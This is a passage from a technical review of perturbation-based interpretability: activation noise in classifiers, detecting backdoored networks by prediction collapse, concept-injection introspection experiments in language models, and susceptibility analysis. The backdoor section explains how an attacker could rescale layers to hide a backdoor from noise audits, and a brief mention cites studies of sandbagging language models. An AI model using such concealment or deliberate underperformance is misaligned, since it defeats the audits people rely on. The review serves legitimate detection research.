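|*r*new| ≤ |*W*|·|*r*| + |*b*|

where |*W*| is the most that the weights can stretch a vector. The same step works for every later layer, and *r* stays bounded because pixel values are bounded.

For example, suppose the image is a single number *x* between 0 and 1. The first layer outputs *x*, and the second doubles its input and adds 1. If the noise draw is 0.5 in the first layer and 0 in the second, the second activation is 2·(*x* + 0.5·σ) + 1, which equals σ + (2*x* + 1). Since 2*x* + 1 always lies between 1 and 3, the activation is between 11 and 13 at σ = 10, and between 1,001 and 1,003 at σ = 1,000.

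The class scores split in the same way. Suppose that, for one draw of the noise, the noise part puts the leading class ahead of the runner-up by σ·δ, and that the remainder and the output biases can together change any score by at most *C*. They can then close a gap of at most 2*C*, so every image gets the same prediction once σ exceeds 2*C*/δ. With *C* = 5 and δ = 0.1, this holds for any σ above 100. Another draw may favour another class, but the tally of predictions over many draws approaches the same distribution for every image.

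The proof covers plain ReLU networks and does not show how much noise a real classifier needs. Ren and colleagues tested two standard designs, ResNet-18 and Inception, trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The tallies for different images quickly became almost identical as the noise grew. The same happened when they added noise to the pixels or weights instead.

### What noise in the image can reach

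Small noise ε in the pixels changes a layer's activations by about *J*·ε, where the matrix *J* contains each unit's sensitivity to each pixel value. *J*·ε is a combination of the columns of *J*, one for each pixel value. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, while a first layer with 64 filters, a common size, can compute 65,536 activations. Small pixel noise can therefore move the layer in at most 3,072 of its 65,536 dimensions. It moves the layer furthest in the directions that the earlier weights amplify, whereas noise added to the activations is equally strong in all directions.

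Networks A and B are an extreme case, because only activation noise can make their two hidden units differ.

Ren and colleagues describe pixel noise as a special case of activation noise. They present activation noise's ability to produce more internal states as an advantage, but the extra states are mostly off-distribution, which limits what we can learn from them about the network's ordinary behaviour.

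### Escape noise

Ren and colleagues summarise how well a prediction withstands small noise with the image's escape noise, the smallest σ at which its predicted class comes up in no more than half the runs. For one typical photograph of a horse, the classifier still mostly predicted "horse" at σ = 0.2. For an unusual one, the prediction changed to "bird" or "airplane" at a lower σ.

The researchers compared escape noise with the memorisation score, which measures how much a network's success on an image depends on having trained on it. For example, an image scores 0.75 if networks label it correctly 95% of the time when they were trained on it and 20% of the time when they weren't. On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, images with high scores had much lower escape noise on average. Computing memorisation scores requires training many networks, while escape noise needs only one, so it could be a substitute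 that takes less computation. But the published comparison is between averages, so it doesn't show how accurately escape noise would pick out individual memorised images. Adding noise to the pixels gave similar trends, so finding memorised images may not require access to the activations.

Escape noise is not just another measure of confidence. During training, a network's average confidence rose steadily while its average escape noise hardly changed.

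Ren and colleagues also trained networks on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10, randomly labeling a larger share of the images each time. Average escape noise fell steadily as that share rose, as it did in two other combinations of dataset and network. They conclude that random labels fragment the network's internal representation of each class.

This comparison is less reliable because it is between different networks. Suppose a unit outputs 3 and the next layer multiplies this by 2, so it contributes 6. Adding noise of size 1 to the unit's output changes the contribution by 2. If we multiply the unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, it outputs 30 and still contributes 6, but the same noise changes the contribution by only 0.2. The two networks give identical answers on every image, yet the second has higher escape noise. Networks trained on random labels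 could therefore have lower escape noise partly because their activations are smaller.

Pixel noise avoids this problem because rescaling a hidden unit doesn't change how the network responds to any image. When Ren and colleagues repeated the experiment with pixel noise, they found no consistent fall. The fragmentation may be visible only inside the network, as they believe, or the size of the activations may explain some of the original result. Measuring the noise as a fraction of each layer's usual activation would help to decide between these explanations. Rescaling can't explain the link with memorisation scores, because the images in each of those comparisons all go through the same network.

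### Two classes that share the same images

In another experiment, Ren and colleagues knew in advance which classes the network should confuse. They picked two CIFAR-10 classes, deleted all the images of one and gave its label to a random half of the other's images. If the classes were "cat" and "truck", for instance, half the cats would be labeled "truck". Nothing in a picture indicates which of the two labels it should have.

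As activation noise increased, images from the original class became more likely to get the reassigned label. Noise in the pixels or the weights caused no consistent shift toward that label. Ren and colleagues conclude that activation noise follows the structure the network has learned more closely than noise in the pixels or weights does.

The design is good because the right answer is known, but the failure of pixel noise is puzzling. If a network's scores for two labels are nearly tied, a small disturbance of any kind should often change which is higher. Perhaps pixel noise moves both scores together, since both depend on the same features of the image, or perhaps the noise destroyed those features before the label could switch. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

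### Collapse in backdoored networks

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker trains into a network. The network assigns any image containing a certain trigger, such as a small patch of pixels, to the attacker's target class, but behaves normally on other images. Without using any triggers, Ren and colleagues added large activation noise to networks with backdoors from five attack methods, in three combinations of network design and dataset.

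Networks without a backdoor spread their predictions over many classes, while nearly all runs of the backdoored networks ended in the target class. Ren and colleagues measured the spread with normalised entropy, which is 0 if every run ends in the same class and 1 if the runs are divided equally among all classes. The entropy was consistently near 0 in backdoored networks. Predictions also collapsed into one class with two other activation functions, and the type of random noise made little difference to how many runs ended in each class.

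The effect was weaker in DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, which processes images with attention layers. As the noise grew, the predictions of backdoored versions first concentrated on the target class and then partly spread out again, so a search using a single, very large σ could miss the backdoor. Ren and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a backdoor distorts only part of a transformer's representation.

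### Comparing noise at equal strength

When Ren and colleagues added large noise to the input pixels of backdoored CIFAR-100 networks, the predictions stopped depending on the image but did not concentrate on the backdoor's target class. They take this as evidence that perturbing activations reveals something that pixel noise does not.

The experiments didn't compare the kinds of noise at equal effective strength. They clipped noisy pixels to the normal range of 0 to 1. At σ = 10, this sets about 96% of pixel values to exactly 0 or 1, so stronger pixel noise changes almost nothing, while activation noise can grow without limit. They also used one σ for all the weights, although weights differ in size between layers, so the same noise may overwhelm one layer and barely affect another. The experiment with shared images used a σ for weights that was a tenth of the σ for activations, but this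 doesn't ensure equally strong effects. A fairer comparison would choose σ separately for each kind of noise, so that all three lower accuracy by the same amount or move the last hidden layer equally far.

Pixel noise had exposed backdoors before. Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney (2020), in *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware*, found that a backdoor's target class acts as a "sink" that attracts predictions as pixel noise grows. Their formula for a noisy image has no clipping step, and they used values of σ up to 100. At σ = 100, a clean CIFAR-100 network was never more than 95% confident about images of pure noise, while two backdoored versions were that confident on 98.8% and 99.9% of them. The signal was weaker in some other networks, including one with a different design in which confident predictions rose only from 0.3%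 to 43.6%.

Clipping may therefore be why Ren and colleagues saw no such effect with pixel noise, though their networks and some of their triggers also differed.

Adding noise to a model's weights can also reveal hidden behaviour. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) reported that it raised the scores of language models that were deliberately underperforming. But in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that the method was unreliable and could not distinguish deliberate from unintentional underperformance.

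### Far from ordinary activations

Ren and colleagues write that the large-noise limit depends on the trained model, including its biases, but the *v* they construct contains no biases, so the limit does not depend on them. Networks that behave differently on ordinary images can therefore have the same limit. For example, suppose two classifiers each have one hidden unit whose output equals *x*, and both give class A a score of *x*. The first gives class B a constant score of 0.5, and the second gives it 0.9. They disagree about every image with *x* between 0.5 and 0.9, yet with very large noise on the hidden unit, both choose A in half the runs.

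Unusual images can have the opposite effect, so that the biases largely determine the output. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on images and texts that were increasingly unlike their training data. The signal from the input usually shrank in the later layers, and predictions drifted towards the best constant guess, which for a classifier means giving each label a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. Kang and colleagues report exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool the network. A network's behaviour far from its training data therefore depends on how the input differs from that data.

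This drift may also explain why clean CIFAR-100 networks seemed to collapse onto one class under pixel noise in Ren and colleagues' tests. The 100 classes are equally common, so the best constant guess gives each a probability of 1%. If one class always received 1.1%, it would be the top prediction in every run. Counting only top predictions would then show a complete collapse, even if the network gave all the classes nearly equal probabilities.

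### Other causes of a collapse

A collapse under activation noise shows that the weights favour one class, but either a backdoor or unbalanced training data could be the reason. Attackers commonly create backdoors by adding the trigger to some training images and changing their labels to the target class, which also makes that class more common. CIFAR-100, for example, has 500 training images per class. If an attacker relabels 5% of all the images, chosen evenly from every class, the target class ends up with 2,975 images, about six times as many as the 475 in each other class. Ren and colleagues compared backdoored networks with benign ones, but not with benign ones trained on similarly unbalanced data. That comparison would show whether the collapse can happen without a trigger.

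A network can favour one class even before training. In *Initial Guessing Bias*, Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023) gave photographs of cats and dogs to untrained networks with random weights. One design that used ReLU usually put nearly all the photographs in the same class. ReLU never outputs a negative number, so its average output is positive even when its input is random. The output weights turn these averages into higher scores for some classes, regardless of the image. Large activation noise creates similar conditions because it feeds random numbers through ReLU layers and makes the biases irrelevant.

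Random weights would favour an arbitrary class, so this can't explain why a backdoored network favours the attacker's target. It could, however, explain why Ren and colleagues saw a stronger collapse in deeper networks. They suggested that deeper networks have more capacity to devote to the target. Francazi and colleagues found that depth amplifies an existing preference for one class even without training, so deeper networks might collapse more strongly whatever caused the preference.

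The head start also helps explain what happened when Ren and colleagues added noise to one layer at a time. Noise in early layers gave sharply concentrated predictions, while noise in later layers gave more varied ones. Noise added after the last ReLU creates no head start. Each draw of noise is as likely as its opposite, and when the noise is very large, the opposite draw reverses the ranking of the classes. A class that wins with one draw therefore comes last with the other, so no class can win more than half the runs.

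An attacker could use this to hide a backdoor in a plain ReLU network. They could divide the last hidden layer's incoming weights and biases by 1,000 and multiply its outgoing weights by 1,000 without changing any prediction. The noise added after that layer would then overwhelm everything arriving from earlier layers, and the target could win only about half the runs. This follows from the formula for *v*, but Ren and colleagues did not test it. Scaling the noise in each layer to the usual size of that layer's activations would prevent the attacker from hiding the backdoor this way.

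## Injecting a concept and asking the model what it notices

Ren and colleagues added noise to image classifiers and counted the predictions for each class. A language model can also answer questions, so researchers can change its activations, ask it whether anything happened, and use its answer as the measurement.

A model's reports about its own internal states are normally weak evidence. Language models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts, so a model can produce a convincing description that matches nothing inside it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) got around this by adding a vector for a known concept to a model's activations and checking whether the model reported that concept. He calls this method concept injection, and he tested it on nine Claude models made by Anthropic, where he works.

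### How the experiment works

To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded the residual stream just before the reply, and subtracted the average for 100 other words. He made vectors for 50 words this way.

Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half the trials. He then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. On injected trials, he multiplied the vector by a strength of 1, 2, 4 or 8 and added it to the residual stream at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the reply. He ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength.

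Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. To succeed, a reply had to be coherent, claim to detect an injected thought before naming the concept, and name the right concept. By this standard, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at their best settings. Opus 4.1 did best when the concept was injected about two thirds of the way through the model's layers at a strength of 2 or 4. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the nine models claimed to detect one.

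The 20% is probably slightly too high, because it is the best result from many settings with only 50 trials each. But the model never claimed a detection without an injection, so it is very unlikely to have named the right concept in ten of 50 trials by luck.

Lindsey also describes how the other trials failed. At low strengths, the models typically denied detecting anything. At high strengths, the concept dominated the reply. Injecting "vegetables", for example, produced "fruits and vegetables are good for me". In one trial with "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought, then added that the ocean remained calm.

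### Other ways to get the right answer

Adding a vector for bread makes a model more likely to write about bread, so naming the concept is weak evidence that the model noticed the injection. Lindsey gives the example of a model that, prompted by the question, starts its answer with "I am thinking about" and then writes "love" because the injection made that word more likely. The report is true, but the model did not need to monitor its own state to produce it.

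The "yes" that comes before the name is therefore more informative. But the model might say "yes" simply because that gives it a chance to talk about bread. To test this, Lindsey told the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it could mention bread either way. Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

The injection might also make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The injections did not make "yes" more common.

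This control can miss a general shift towards "yes" if the model's confidence differs greatly between questions. Suppose the logit for "yes" is 5 below the logit for "no" on the detection question and 12 below it on the underwater question, and an injection raises the "yes" logit by 5 on both. The probability of "yes" then rises from 0.7% to 50% on the detection question but stays below 0.1% on the underwater question.

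Comparing the logits directly avoids this problem. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) did this in Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. Without an injection, the logit for "yes" was 3.96 below the logit for "no" on the detection question. The strongest injection in the earliest layer raised it by 3.19 on that question and by 3.22 on factual questions whose answer is no. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999. In this model, the apparent detection was entirely a general shift towards "yes".

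Larger models gave a different result. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, which have 235 billion and 405 billion parameters. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to intermediate layers, to read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at those layers. On the detection question, injections often made "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more likely relative to "no" in the middle layers, even when the model ultimately answered no. On factual questions whose answer is no, injections made "yes" less likely relative to "no".

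Lederman and Mahowald also tried questions much closer to the original, such as whether *another* model had received an injection. For many injection layers, the injected model said yes to this as often as it did about itself. In later experiments, they therefore used only settings where it said yes more often about itself. Even at one of these settings, Qwen3-235B said on 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and on 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes to the original question more often than to either of these, but some of those answers may come from the same tendency to agree with strange suggestions.

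### Asking which sentence changed

Hahami and colleagues used a task that a model can't solve by favoring the answer "yes". They showed Llama 3.1 8B ten numbered sentences, injected a concept into one of them and asked which one it was. At the best injection layer and strength, the model chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It also picked the more strongly injected of two sentences up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each sentence was the target in turn, so a preference for certain sentences or positions can't explain the result.

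Both abilities disappeared when the injection was in later layers. An injection in the first few layers acts much like a change to the words, so the model may have picked the sentence that read most strangely. That would still require it to compare perturbed activations with unperturbed ones, but it wouldn't have to represent the difference as a fact about itself.

### Stopping the injection before the answer

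In Lindsey's main experiment, the injection continues while the model writes, so it can affect every word of the reply. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues stopped the injection before the model replied. They injected a concept into layers 21 to 42 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 64-layer model, while it processed the first part of a fixed conversation. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message. Only the stored activations from the earlier text could carry any trace of the injection.

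With a plain prompt, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also included the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how a transformer could access its earlier states, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. The logit lens showed a strong signal for "yes" in the later layers, but the signal weakened sharply in the last two or three.

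Responses to factual questions with clear answers shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points. Responses to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts they shifted more than responses to the detection question. The underwater control is weak because the model is already sure of the answer, so its response is unlikely to shift much.

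The prompt's wording also mattered in ways that are hard to explain. When the researchers asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", accuracy averaged over injected and uninjected runs was 68% with no document and 84% with meaningless filler text. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document about introspection *lowered* accuracy on the original question from 75% to 38%. Falsely telling Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that the researchers had altered its weights gave similar results to telling it the truth, so its answers don't show that it can tell what kind of change they made.

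Lindsey had also tried an injection that ended before he questioned the model about its answer. He asked a model for the word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. When he then asked whether the model had meant to say it, the model usually called it an accident. Opus 4.1 did so less often if he had injected the concept "bread" into the activations for the original sentence. Injecting the concept after the written answer had no similar effect.

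Lindsey concludes that the model checks its earlier activations for what it had intended to say. A simpler explanation may be that the injection alters the model's representation of the sentence so that "bread" fits, and the model judges this fit without consulting any record of an intention. Injection worked best just over halfway through the model and had no effect at the layer that worked best for detecting thoughts, so the two results probably depend on different mechanisms.

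### Detecting an injection without naming it

Lindsey's success rate combines detection with correct naming. Lederman and Mahowald scored them separately, using 821 concepts.

| Model | Claimed an injection (lowest and highest layer) | Also named the concept (lowest and highest layer) | Claimed an injection when there was none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
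| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

When Qwen3-235B named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. "Apple" was also the most common wrong answer in Llama 3.1 405B, at 21%. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, then default to a typical noun unless the injection pushes the right word into the reply.

The wrong answers support this less than they seem to. The grading instructions were very lenient about what counted as the right concept, so the grader may have marked close answers correct. The remaining wrong answers would then look unrelated to the injected concept whatever the mechanism.

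Three further tests don't depend on the wrong answers in this way. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the reply, Qwen3-235B said it detected something almost as often as before, but for injections in the middle and later layers it mentioned the concept much less often. When they placed the concept word earlier in the conversation, correct naming rose more than detection did, and false detections stayed at zero. Correct names came later in the reply, after about 15 to 43 words depending on the layer, while wrong ones came after about 12. Naming therefore seems to depend mostly on the continuing push towards the concept.

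Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found information about the concept after the injection had stopped. They asked the model to choose the injected concept from a shuffled list of nine and read its answer with the logit lens near the last layer. Under the best prompt, the answers carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17. The answer was correct 99.9% of the time for "programming" but never for "cats" or "bread". Under the same prompt, the model was no better than chance at reporting whether an injection had happened. Information about the concept can therefore persist and affect an answer even when the model can't reliably report the injection.

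### What happens to incoherent replies

Strong injections often produce garbled text, which researchers count differently. Lindsey counted incoherent replies as failures. Lederman and Mahowald left them out of the count, so their percentages cover only replies that made sense.

Suppose 1,000 injections produce 40 coherent replies that claim a detection, 60 that deny one and 900 that are garbled. The detection rate is 40% of the coherent replies but only 4% of all trials. The garbled replies don't show what the model would have answered, so the rate if every reply had been coherent could be anywhere from 4% to 94%.

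The coherent replies are also not a random sample, because they come more often from concepts and settings that disturb the model less, whereas nearly all uninjected runs are coherent. This could make the detection rate too high or too low. A second choice more clearly favours a high rate. For Llama 3.1 405B, Lederman and Mahowald kept only strengths at which the detection rate reached at least 25% at some layer and at least 5% of the replies were coherent at every layer.

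Leaving out garbled replies can't turn a denial into a claim of detection, so it doesn't explain why these models claimed to detect an injection only when there was one. But it makes the rates hard to compare. The figure most comparable to Lindsey's 20% is Qwen3-235B's 13.9% naming rate, not its 53.9% detection rate, and even the naming rate leaves out trials that Lindsey would have counted.

### Inside the model

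In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey (2026), looked for the components that produce the "yes". Working mainly with Gemma 3 27B and 500 concepts, they found a group of features in the later layers, which they call gates, that promote the answer "no". Soon after the injection, other features respond to the disturbance and suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different suppressing features, but these all act on a common set of gates. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's view, since a shared gate can indicate that something happened without indicating what it was.

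A single direction that favours "yes" cannot fully explain why the model claims to detect injected concepts. If it could, reversing a vector that produces "yes" should favour "no". Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model often detected and injected the difference between their vectors in both directions. In 23.3% of the pairs, the model claimed a detection for both directions. They did find one direction that accounts for part of the difference between concepts.

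They also removed the direction associated with refusing requests, because they suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts while learning to refuse. At a strength of 2, claims of detection on injected trials rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false claims rose from 0% to 7.3%. The rate at which the model both detected the concept and named it correctly rose from 4.6% to 24.1%.

The removal may have made the model more likely to say yes without making it better at detecting injections. In a simple illustration, which is not part of the study by Macar and colleagues, each run produces a signal drawn from a bell curve, an injection raises the curve's mean by 1.8 standard deviations, and the model says yes when the signal exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 1.45 gives 7% false detections and 64% true ones. Raising the threshold to 3.04 gives 0.1% and 11%, close to what Macar and colleagues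 measured before the removal. This agrees with their conclusion that the model already had the ability and that ordinary prompts under-use it.

Training affects that threshold too. The version of Gemma trained only to predict text produced reports of an injection on about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues also followed another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, through its published training stages. It began to separate injected from uninjected trials only after preference training, which shows a model pairs of replies and makes the better one more likely. The difference between true and false detection rates was 14.4 percentage points after training on the normal pairs and 0.6 after training on shuffled preferences.

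Training a model directly on the task also works. Macar and colleagues learned a single constant vector that, when added to the activations, raised detection of concepts not used in training by 75 percentage points without increasing false detections. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter model could name briefly injected concepts it had not seen in training. Like a successful probe, such training shows that the information is available, but not that the untrained model was using it.

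### Competing explanations

| Explanation | What it explains | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Injections favour "yes" on every question | Yes-or-no answers in Llama 3.1 8B | Why "yes" becomes less likely on factual questions in larger models |
| Injections make the model write about the concept | Much of the correct naming | Claims of detection that come with a wrong name |
| The model detects that its activations don't fit the context | Detection without naming, and the gates in Gemma | "Yes" answers about another model or about having hands |
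| The model recognises the change as a change to its own state | Detection, and higher "yes" rates about itself at some layers | Why it accepts a false account of what the researchers changed |

The third explanation seems best supported for the larger models, along with some tendency to agree. The best test to separate the third explanation from the fourth would be to make the context equally odd by changing the text instead of the activations. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel that did this and found that models that passed the usual detection test could not reliably distinguish the two kinds of change.

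Lindsey sets four requirements for a model's report to count as introspection. The report must be accurate, depend on the state it describes, and do so through a route inside the model rather than through words the model has already written. Successful trials give good evidence of these three. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state before reporting it, and Lindsey says his experiments give only indirect evidence of this.

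### Learning from interventions on itself

*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) replaces the verbal report with a numerical prediction. The system switches off its own components, measures how much its output changes, and trains a predictor on the results. The system then has to predict the effects of interventions it has not tried.

The main tests used an artificial network of 24 components whose roles Tomaszewski had set but hidden from the predictor. He measured the effect *C* of each intervention as the average squared change in the output probability, divided by that probability's normal variance. For two components *i* and *j*, the interaction is

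*J* = *C*(both) − *C*(*i*) − *C*(*j*)

If either component is sufficient on its own, removing one might have an effect of 0 and removing both an effect of 0.2, so *J* is 0.2. If both are necessary, removing either one or both might have an effect of 0.2, so *J* is −0.2.

The system tried all 24 single removals and between 4 and 56 of the 276 possible pairs. Over 30 repetitions, the average error on untried interventions fell from 0.0335 with 4 pairs to 0.0148 with 56. In a separate experiment, matching the pair results to the wrong interventions raised the error from 0.0138 to 0.0740, so the predictor had learned what particular interventions do and not just how large effects usually are. It identified components that could replace each other, but did not reliably identify pairs that had to work together.

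Tomaszewski then let the system choose a change to its own structure, scoring each choice from 0 for the best available option to 1 for the worst. Choices based on the predictions averaged 0.26, compared with 0.38 for random choices. This was not significantly better than a simpler method that used the measured effects directly. In a larger image classifier, choosing repairs with a predictor also worked no better than testing them directly with the same number of trials.

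An outside researcher with the same list of interventions and results could train the same predictor, so the word "self" adds little here. Lindsey favours a definition by Song and colleagues under which introspection must be more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same resources. Tomaszewski's system does not meet that standard, and he does not claim that it introspects. But its predictions are easier to check than a model's claim to have noticed a thought, because anyone can carry out the untried intervention and measure the error.

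## Changing the training data slightly and measuring the response

Tomaszewski's system switched off components of a trained network. Changing the training data instead alters the weights that training produces. Measuring the effect directly means retraining the network for every change, which takes a lot of compute. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a method borrowed from physics to estimate the effect of a very small change without retraining.

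In physics, a response function describes how a measured quantity changes under a small outside influence. Magnetic susceptibility is the rate at which a material's magnetisation changes as an external magnetic field increases. Physicists can also work it out without changing the field, because heat makes the magnetisation fluctuate, and the more it fluctuates, the more strongly it responds to a weak field. Baker and colleagues treat a network's weights like the magnet and a change in the training data like the field. In place of heat, they use random variation of the weights around their trained values.

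### A derivative that needs no retraining

Suppose we replace a share *h* of the training data with data from another source, such as computer code. If *L*(*w*) is the average loss on the original data for weights *w*, and *L*′(*w*) is the average loss on the new source, the loss on the mixture is

*L*(*w*, *h*) = (1 − *h*)·*L*(*w*) + *h*·*L*′(*w*)

Now consider all the weight settings near the trained weights *w*\*. Give each one a probability proportional to exp(−*N*·*L*(*w*, *h*)), multiplied by a factor that shrinks with distance from *w*\*. The number *N* sets how strongly the distribution favours a low loss. If φ(*w*) is the quantity we want to measure and ⟨φ⟩ is its average over these weight settings, the susceptibility is

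χ = (1/*N*)·d⟨φ⟩/d*h*, at *h* = 0

Write Δ*L* for *L*′ − *L*. Raising *h* multiplies the probability of each weight setting by exp(−*N*·*h*·Δ*L*), and then all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Settings with an above-average Δ*L* therefore become less likely. If those settings also tend to have a high φ, the average of φ falls. Differentiating gives

χ = −(⟨φ·Δ*L*⟩ − ⟨φ⟩·⟨Δ*L*⟩) = −Cov(φ, Δ*L*)

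The covariance is taken at *h* = 0, so a researcher can estimate it by sampling weight settings around *w*\* on the original data and recording φ and Δ*L* for each. Baker and colleagues sampled with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which takes ordinary training steps but adds random noise to each one and keeps pulling the weights back towards *w*\*.

For a component such as an attention head, φ is the rise in the original loss when that head's weights vary and all other weights stay at their trained values.

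### One weight and two data sources

A model with a single weight shows why the covariance works. (The numbers are an illustration.) Let the original loss be *w*²/2, which is lowest at 0, and let the loss on the new source be 3(*w* − 1)²/2, which is lowest at 1. The minimum of the mixture is then at

*w* = 3*h*/(1 + 2*h*)

As *h* rises from 0, the minimum starts to move at a rate of 3.

If *N* is 100 and we ignore the factor that keeps weights near *w*\*, the sampled weights at *h* = 0 form a bell curve around 0 with variance 0.01. Δ*L* is *w*² − 3*w* + 1.5, and its covariance with *w* is −3 × 0.01. The susceptibility of *w* is therefore 0.03, and multiplying by *N* gives back the rate of 3. We can thus use the spread of the weights around the old minimum to calculate how fast the minimum would move.

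When φ is the loss-based quantity *w*²/2, moving the minimum has no first-order effect on it, because the original loss is flat at its lowest point. The susceptibility is −0.0001 rather than zero because the new source makes the mixture's loss curve steeper, which keeps the sampled weights closer to the minimum. (If the loss isn't a parabola, a moving minimum can contribute too.) A head's susceptibility is therefore closer to measuring how tightly the data constrain its weights than how far they would move. Baker and colleagues relate it to the local learning coefficient, a measure of a solution's complexity that is low when many nearby weight settings do almost as well.

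### Sorting the heads of a small language model

Baker and colleagues applied the method to a language model with three million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads. They probed it with data sources, such as code or legal text, and with single tokens in context. The response to a data source is the average of the responses to its tokens, so token measurements can predict the response to any source.

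They sampled 20,000 tokens from each dataset and arranged the results in a response matrix, with a row for each token and a column for each head. They then used principal component analysis on each layer to find the patterns that account for most of the variation.

| Pattern | Share of variance (first layer, second layer) | Tokens that stand out | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3%, 99.1% | Word endings against word starts and spaces | All respond alike |
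| 2 | 1.8%, 0.4% | Repeated sequences against word endings | The induction circuit against the rest |
| 3 | 0.7%, 0.1% | Closing brackets | Five heads, including three already linked to bracket matching |

The heads on one side of the second pattern were exactly the five that earlier work on the same model had placed in the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. Randomly assigning a layer's eight heads to the two sides would match the known division about once in 128 tries. The circuit also appeared in the second pattern in all four models that Baker and colleagues examined, each trained from a different random start. The match is therefore very unlikely to be luck, even though the pattern accounts for little of the variance.

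After subtracting each head's average, a negative value in the matrix means that changes to the head's weights that lower the overall loss also tend to make the token more likely. Baker and colleagues call this expression and the opposite suppression. The induction circuit tends to express repeated sequences, while the other heads suppress them. Expression and suppression are not the same as the direct effects of the negative name movers in GPT-2 Small. In a preliminary search, Baker and colleagues found no simple relation between the signs in their matrix and direct effects on the output scores.

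The susceptibilities also barely correlated with how much ablation changed the loss on a token. So they contain information that ablation doesn't, but ablation can't confirm their individual values.

### Following the structure through training

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) repeated the measurements on the same model at four points in training, from step 900 to step 49,900. It plotted the tokens as points, placing tokens with similar responses close together.

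At step 900, the cloud was long and thin, and tokens of different kinds were mostly mixed. The first pattern accounted for 98.8% of the variance at that step and 95.2% by the end of training. Most of the sorting by kind happened between steps 900 and 9,000. As the induction circuit formed, repeated sequences separated from the other tokens and the cloud grew thicker.

A group of spaces and line breaks also split off from the main body. Nobody had described this structure before, and Wang, Baker and colleagues interpret it as a mechanism for counting spacing tokens. The method that draws such clouds can distort distances, but the average responses for each kind of token don't depend on the drawing, and they showed the same development. The overall layout was also similar in all four models.

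### Do components that respond alike share a function?

Wang, Baker and colleagues compare their reasoning to "guilt by association" in genetics, where researchers infer that genes which respond together to many conditions work together. This inference has limits in their own model. All the heads respond alike in the first pattern, which accounts for nearly all the variance, yet earlier ablations showed that the heads have different functions. Heads on the same side of the second pattern also differ. In the first layer, two of them attend to the previous token and one attends to the current token. Responding together is better evidence that these heads belong to one circuit than that they compute the same thing.

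The conclusion also depends on the probes. Suppose one head handles repeated names and another handles brackets, and the only probes are code, which has plenty of both, and poetry, which has little of either. Both heads might have responses of 2 to code and 0 to poetry and so look identical. Legal text with many repeated names and few brackets would separate them. This is the problem of excitation again, because the probes must vary in every way that distinguishes the components.

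The same caution applies to inputs that cause similar responses. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, measured 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, and found 510 clusters. One contained the exponent 2 in mathematical expressions, and another contained words such as "thus" and "therefore". Their theory describes a token's response as a sum over patterns in the data:

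response = *s*₁·*r*₁ + *s*₂·*r*₂ + … − a constant

Each *s* measures how strongly a pattern explains why the token follows its context, and each *r* measures how strongly the model's components respond to that pattern. Tokens with similar *s* values will have similar responses. But if the model has not learned pattern 2, *r*₂ is close to zero, and tokens that differ only in *s*₂ will also cluster together. Tokens may therefore share a cluster because the model has learned a similarity between them or because it doesn't distinguish them.

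About half the clusters matched a feature from sparse autoencoders trained on a larger model, Pythia-70M, so the agreement isn't just a peculiarity of one network. It could still come from the text both models learned from, and therefore doesn't show that the two methods found the same mechanisms.

### Choosing data to produce a structure

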